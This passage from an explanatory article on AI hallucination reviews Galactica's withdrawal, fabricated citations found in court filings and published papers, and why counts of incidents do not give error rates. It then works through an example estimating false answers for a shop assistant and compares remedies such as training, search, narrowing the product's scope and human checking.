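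To test citations, the team cut off 1,869 passages from research papers just before a reference and had the model supply it. The model named the right paper 37% of the time, compared with 8% for the best search tool tested, but it was still wrong nearly two times in three. The score doesn't distinguish wrong but real papers from papers that don't exist.

On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models give truthful answers, Galactica scored 26% and OPT, a general model from Meta, scored 21%. Taylor and colleagues concluded that poor training data could not be the only reason models struggle with this test. They advised against using Galactica for general knowledge and wrote that developers need a way to verify a model's output before building products on it.

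Researchers who tried the demo soon found false output. According to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022), Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, found that it cited nonexistent papers. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, said that 85% of a Wikipedia-style article about him was false. VICE reported that the model credited real authors with papers that do not exist. In The Conversation, researchers who had asked about their own fields wrote that the explanations used the right jargon but mixed up the details of related algorithms.

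### Whether the users were to blame

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, defended Galactica as a demo and compared it to driver assistance, which doesn't replace the driver. After the withdrawal, he complained that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it". A year later, Joelle Pineau, then Meta's head of AI research, told VentureBeat (2023) that Galactica was a research project that people had mistaken for a product. She also said that it hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training, but the article gives no figures.

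Black replied that a warning about hallucinations was not enough, because realistic but false text would get into real scientific papers and be hard to detect. The researchers in The Conversation argued that an explanation only an expert can check is useless to the people who need it.

The article about Marcus is hard to dismiss as misuse, since Meta had advertised that Galactica could "generate Wiki articles". An open text box accepts every request, so users had no way of knowing that the model was much better at equations from mathematics than from economics, or that its makers advised against general questions. Pineau partly conceded this, saying that Meta had misjudged people's expectations and had released the model without a guide to responsible use.

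The critics' evidence is also limited, because they published striking failures and nobody measured how often the demo gave false answers. Withdrawing the demo did little to solve the problem. The Decoder pointed out that researchers might turn to general models that were even less accurate. Two weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also gave false answers, as OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement. A year later, ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users.

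### Invented cases in court

The best-known record of fabrications in real use is Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, which lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, along with some in which AI use was only alleged. The list had 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, 1,492 of them American, according to the legal software vendor Vaquill AI.

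Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 such errors. Of these, 53% were citations of nonexistent cases, 26% were false descriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. In 60% of the American cases, the person responsible had no lawyer.

Judges have made the same mistake. A federal judge in Mississippi issued an order that cited a nonexistent decision, misquoted the law at issue and attributed statements to people who did not exist. He acknowledged that a law clerk had used an AI tool but called the errors clerical. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that on 22 October 2026 an appeals court cancelled the injunction he had granted and sent the case to another judge.

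### Invented references in published papers

Black's prediction about scientific papers also came true, though only in a small share of papers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a count that Topaz and colleagues reported in *The Lancet*. They found 4,046 fabricated references among 125.6 million in biomedical papers, or about one in 31,000. About one in 2,828 papers from 2023 contained at least one fabricated reference, compared with one in 277 from early 2026.

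Zhao and colleagues estimated that four other collections of papers contained about 147,000 invented references from 2025 alone. This is 36 times the *Lancet* total, although each team examined about 2.5 million papers. The teams studied different fields, and the *Lancet* team counted references it had identified while Zhao's team made an estimate, so the true number is very uncertain.

AI researchers also publish invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found them in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) counts 100 invented references in 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. That is about 1% of the papers checked, and three to five reviewers had read each one. The NeurIPS data come from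 GPTZero, which sells detection software and so benefits from attention to the problem, although its staff checked each reference by hand.

In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) began with 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30 as invented. One of the 30 combined the title of a real paper with the names of prominent researchers in the field who had not written it.

### Why a count is not a rate

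To calculate how often a model misleads people, we need to know how many times they used it as well as how many times it misled them. Suppose courts find invented material in 1,000 filings. If people had used a chatbot for 20,000 filings, the rate would be 5%, but if they had used one for 2 million, it would be 0.05%. Charlotin's list doesn't include the filings in which nothing went wrong, so we can't use it to tell which rate is closer.

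The list also misses fabrications that nobody noticed. Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, believes there may be thousands, according to the Los Angeles Times article *How a custody fight over an old dog* (2026). In that dispute, one lawyer cited two invented cases. The opposing firm copied them into its own filings and into a draft order, which the judge signed.

The number of known court cases with fabricated citations can rise because people use models more, because models get worse or because courts check citations more carefully. eDiscovery Today doubts the last explanation, since better detection should also have turned up more cases from earlier years. That is a fair point, but courts have little reason to recheck citations in closed cases. So a rising count is weak evidence about whether newer models fabricate more.

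Comparisons between products have the same problem. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that most of the people caught had used general chatbots, particularly ChatGPT, and that this suggests specialised legal tools are more reliable. They may be, but ChatGPT would also lead the list if more people used it than any other tool.

In the studies of published papers, the researchers knew how many papers they checked. However, they measured how many invented references survived into print, which depends on how many authors used a model and how carefully those authors checked the references. The figure of one in 31,000 for published references therefore does not mean that models have become reliable. Smith and colleagues could not verify 13% of the references that the largest Llama model gave them.

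### Estimating false answers before launch

Since incidents don't provide a rate, a developer has to estimate one for the product. The relationship between accuracy and hallucination rate described earlier gives a simple formula:

false answers = questions × share the model cannot answer correctly × hallucination rate

In an invented example, a shop's assistant receives 1,000 questions, of which 300 are about returns, the subject the developer cares about. In every subject, the model cannot correctly answer 40% of the questions. Its hallucination rate, defined as in AA-Omniscience, is 50%, which means that it gives false answers to half of the questions it does not answer correctly. It therefore gives 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 200 false answers.

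Suppose the developer trains the model on the returns handbook, which cuts the share of returns questions it cannot answer from 40% to 10%. The model now cannot answer 30 questions about returns and 280 others, and it gives false answers to half of them, or 155. If the training also makes the model more willing to guess, as fine-tuning on new facts can, and it answers 60% of these 310 questions falsely, the total is 186. If the developer instead trained the model to decline, so that the rate of false answers fell from 50% to 25% of the original 400 questions it cannot answer, the total would be 100.

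The table adds three choices: search, which is assumed to find the answer to half of the questions the model could not otherwise answer; a narrower product, which takes only questions about returns; and a human checker, who is assumed to catch 80% of false answers.

| Choice | Cannot answer correctly | Hallucination rate | False answers that reach users | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 400 | 50% | 200 | 600 |
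| Handbook training | 310 | 50% | 155 | 690 |
| Handbook training, more guessing | 310 | 60% | 186 | 690 |
| Training to decline | 400 | 25% | 100 | 600 |
| Search | 200 | 50% | 100 | 800 |
| Returns only | 120 | 50% | 60 | 180 |
| Returns only, with handbook training | 30 | 50% | 15 | 270 |
| Human checking | 400 | 50% | 40 | 600 |

For a real product, the developer would need separate figures for each subject, because a model may have learned more about electronics than about customs duties, and its tendency to guess may also differ between them. The developer would then apply the formula to each subject and add the results.

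### Choosing between the remedies

More training data is the best choice when most questions concern one subject and its facts rarely change. In the example, even perfect knowledge of returns would leave 140 false answers from the other 700 questions. If a share s of all questions were about returns, handbook training would leave 200 − 150s false answers. Training the model to decline would leave 100, so handbook training does better only when more than two-thirds of the questions are about returns. If handbook training raised the hallucination rate above about 65%, the product would give more false answers than before.

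Training a model to decline suits broad, unpredictable use because it can reduce false answers on subjects the developer never thought of. The table overstates the benefit by assuming that the model loses no correct answers and becomes equally cautious on every subject. Neither assumption was generally true in the published experiments.

The choice also depends on how much harm a false answer does. If it does as much harm as a correct answer does good, handbook training is better than training to decline, with a net score of 690 − 155 = 535 against 600 − 100 = 500. Training to decline is better if the harm is more than about 1.6 times the good. A developer can also do both, which in the example gives 690 correct answers and, at a rate of 25%, about 78 false ones.

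Search does best in the table among the options that allow all 1,000 questions and need no human checker. This result depends entirely on the assumption that half of the missing answers are in sources the product can search. Half may be too low for obscure published facts. Search can't answer questions about a customer's own order unless the developer connects it to the order system. A model can also misread what it finds, as the legal research tools did.

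### Narrowing what the product will answer

Restricting a product to one subject prevents false answers about other subjects, but in the example it also removes 420 correct answers that the model would have given to the other 700 questions. With handbook training, the narrower product is better than training the model to decline only if a false answer does about four times as much harm as a correct one does good. That may well be true for a product that gives drug doses, but it is unlikely for one that recommends films.

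The software has to enforce the restriction. Taylor and colleagues advised readers of their paper not to use Galactica for general knowledge, but the demo still produced a biography of Marcus. A developer could have a second model sort questions by subject before the first one answers, or allow an answer only when a search of the handbook finds a relevant passage. If the sorting lets through 10% of the other questions, the model receives 70 of them and gives another 14 false answers. This raises the total for the narrow product with handbook training from 15 to 29.

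A filter by subject also doesn't catch questions that are on the subject but that the handbook doesn't answer. For example, it lets through a question about returning a hearing aid even if the handbook doesn't mention medical devices, so the model still has to recognise that the answer is missing.

### What human checking catches

Human checking makes most sense when other people will rely on the answer and the checker can look up the source. It takes a lot of work, because the checker in the example has to read 800 answers to find the 200 false ones. The assumed success rate of 80% may also be too high. Reviewers at NeurIPS missed invented references in 53 accepted papers, and in the custody case neither the opposing lawyers nor the judge looked up the two citations before the judge signed the order. But none of these people had the job of checking references, and someone who did would probably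 catch more.

Asking the model to check its own work is a poor substitute for checking the sources. In a Louisiana case reported by The Straits Times, a law clerk found invented quotations in a draft that a lawyer had written with Claude. The lawyer told Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge then found seven quotations that were missing from the original rulings or misrepresented them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that led to a $5,000 fine, the lawyers responded to doubts about their citations by submitting copies of the decisions, which Charlotin notes ChatGPT had also written.

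How much expertise a checker needs depends on the kind of error. Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a case exists, but checking whether a brief describes a real case correctly requires reading and understanding the decision. The objection to Galactica in The Conversation therefore applies much more to explanations than to references.

### Why tests on the target subject mislead

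Suppose the developer in the example tests only questions about returns. After the model is trained on the handbook and guesses more, its accuracy on these questions rises from 60% to 90%, and its false answers fall from 60 to 18. On the other 700 questions, which the test leaves out, false answers rise from 140 to 168. The developer would see a 70% reduction in false answers, although the reduction across all questions is only 7%.

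Real questions also differ in form from test questions. A test written from the handbook mostly contains clear questions that the handbook answers, but users misspell names, leave out details, ask about products that don't exist and return to an earlier topic after ten messages. PhantomBench and AbstentionBench found large differences in how often models decline to answer, depending on how a question is worded and what is missing from it.

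Public benchmarks based on what real users ask, such as WildBench and FACTS, help only partly. A low WildBench grade could mean a fabrication or just an unhelpful answer, and FACTS keeps only hard questions. A shop also can't use either one to predict what its own customers will ask.

A developer can estimate how often the model gives false answers by drawing a random sample of real questions, checking the replies against the facts, and sorting them into correct, wrong and declined. If 40 of 200 replies are false, the estimate is 20%, with a margin of about 5.5 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. If the developer finds no false answers in 100 replies, the true share could still be about 3%. Detecting rare but dangerous errors, such as wrong drug doses, therefore takes a much larger sample or a separate test.

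A new product has no user questions to sample, so the developer should start with a small group of users and watch what they ask. Pineau said Meta would "manage the release" of Galactica if it were releasing the model again. The first users may not be typical, however, and people who get good answers about returns may start asking about other things. The developer should repeat the measurement after opening the product to everyone and after each change to the model.

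### What users and developers can each do

Courts have mostly held whoever filed the document responsible. "Ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse," wrote the Louisiana judge, who fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a course. Holding a lawyer responsible is reasonable because he has a professional duty to read the cases he cites. It is harsher on people who use a chatbot because they cannot afford a lawyer, and they account for most of the American cases. These rulings concern people's duties to the court, so they do not settle what a developer owes its users.

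The user knows what the answer is for and how much harm an error would do. The developer can measure how often the product makes things up, change how readily it guesses and decide which subjects it will answer questions about. A general warning that the product can make mistakes doesn't help users much, because they still don't know which answers to check. Lawyers have continued to cite invented cases in court filings despite what the Los Angeles Times calls inescapable publicity about earlier incidents.

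Developers could automate some of the checking. An AI legal assistant could look up every case it cites, withhold any it cannot find, and compare every quotation with the text of the decision. A perfect check of this kind would catch the nonexistent cases and false quotations, which made up 73% of the errors in LawDistrict's analysis. Someone would still have to read the cited decisions to find most of the other errors.
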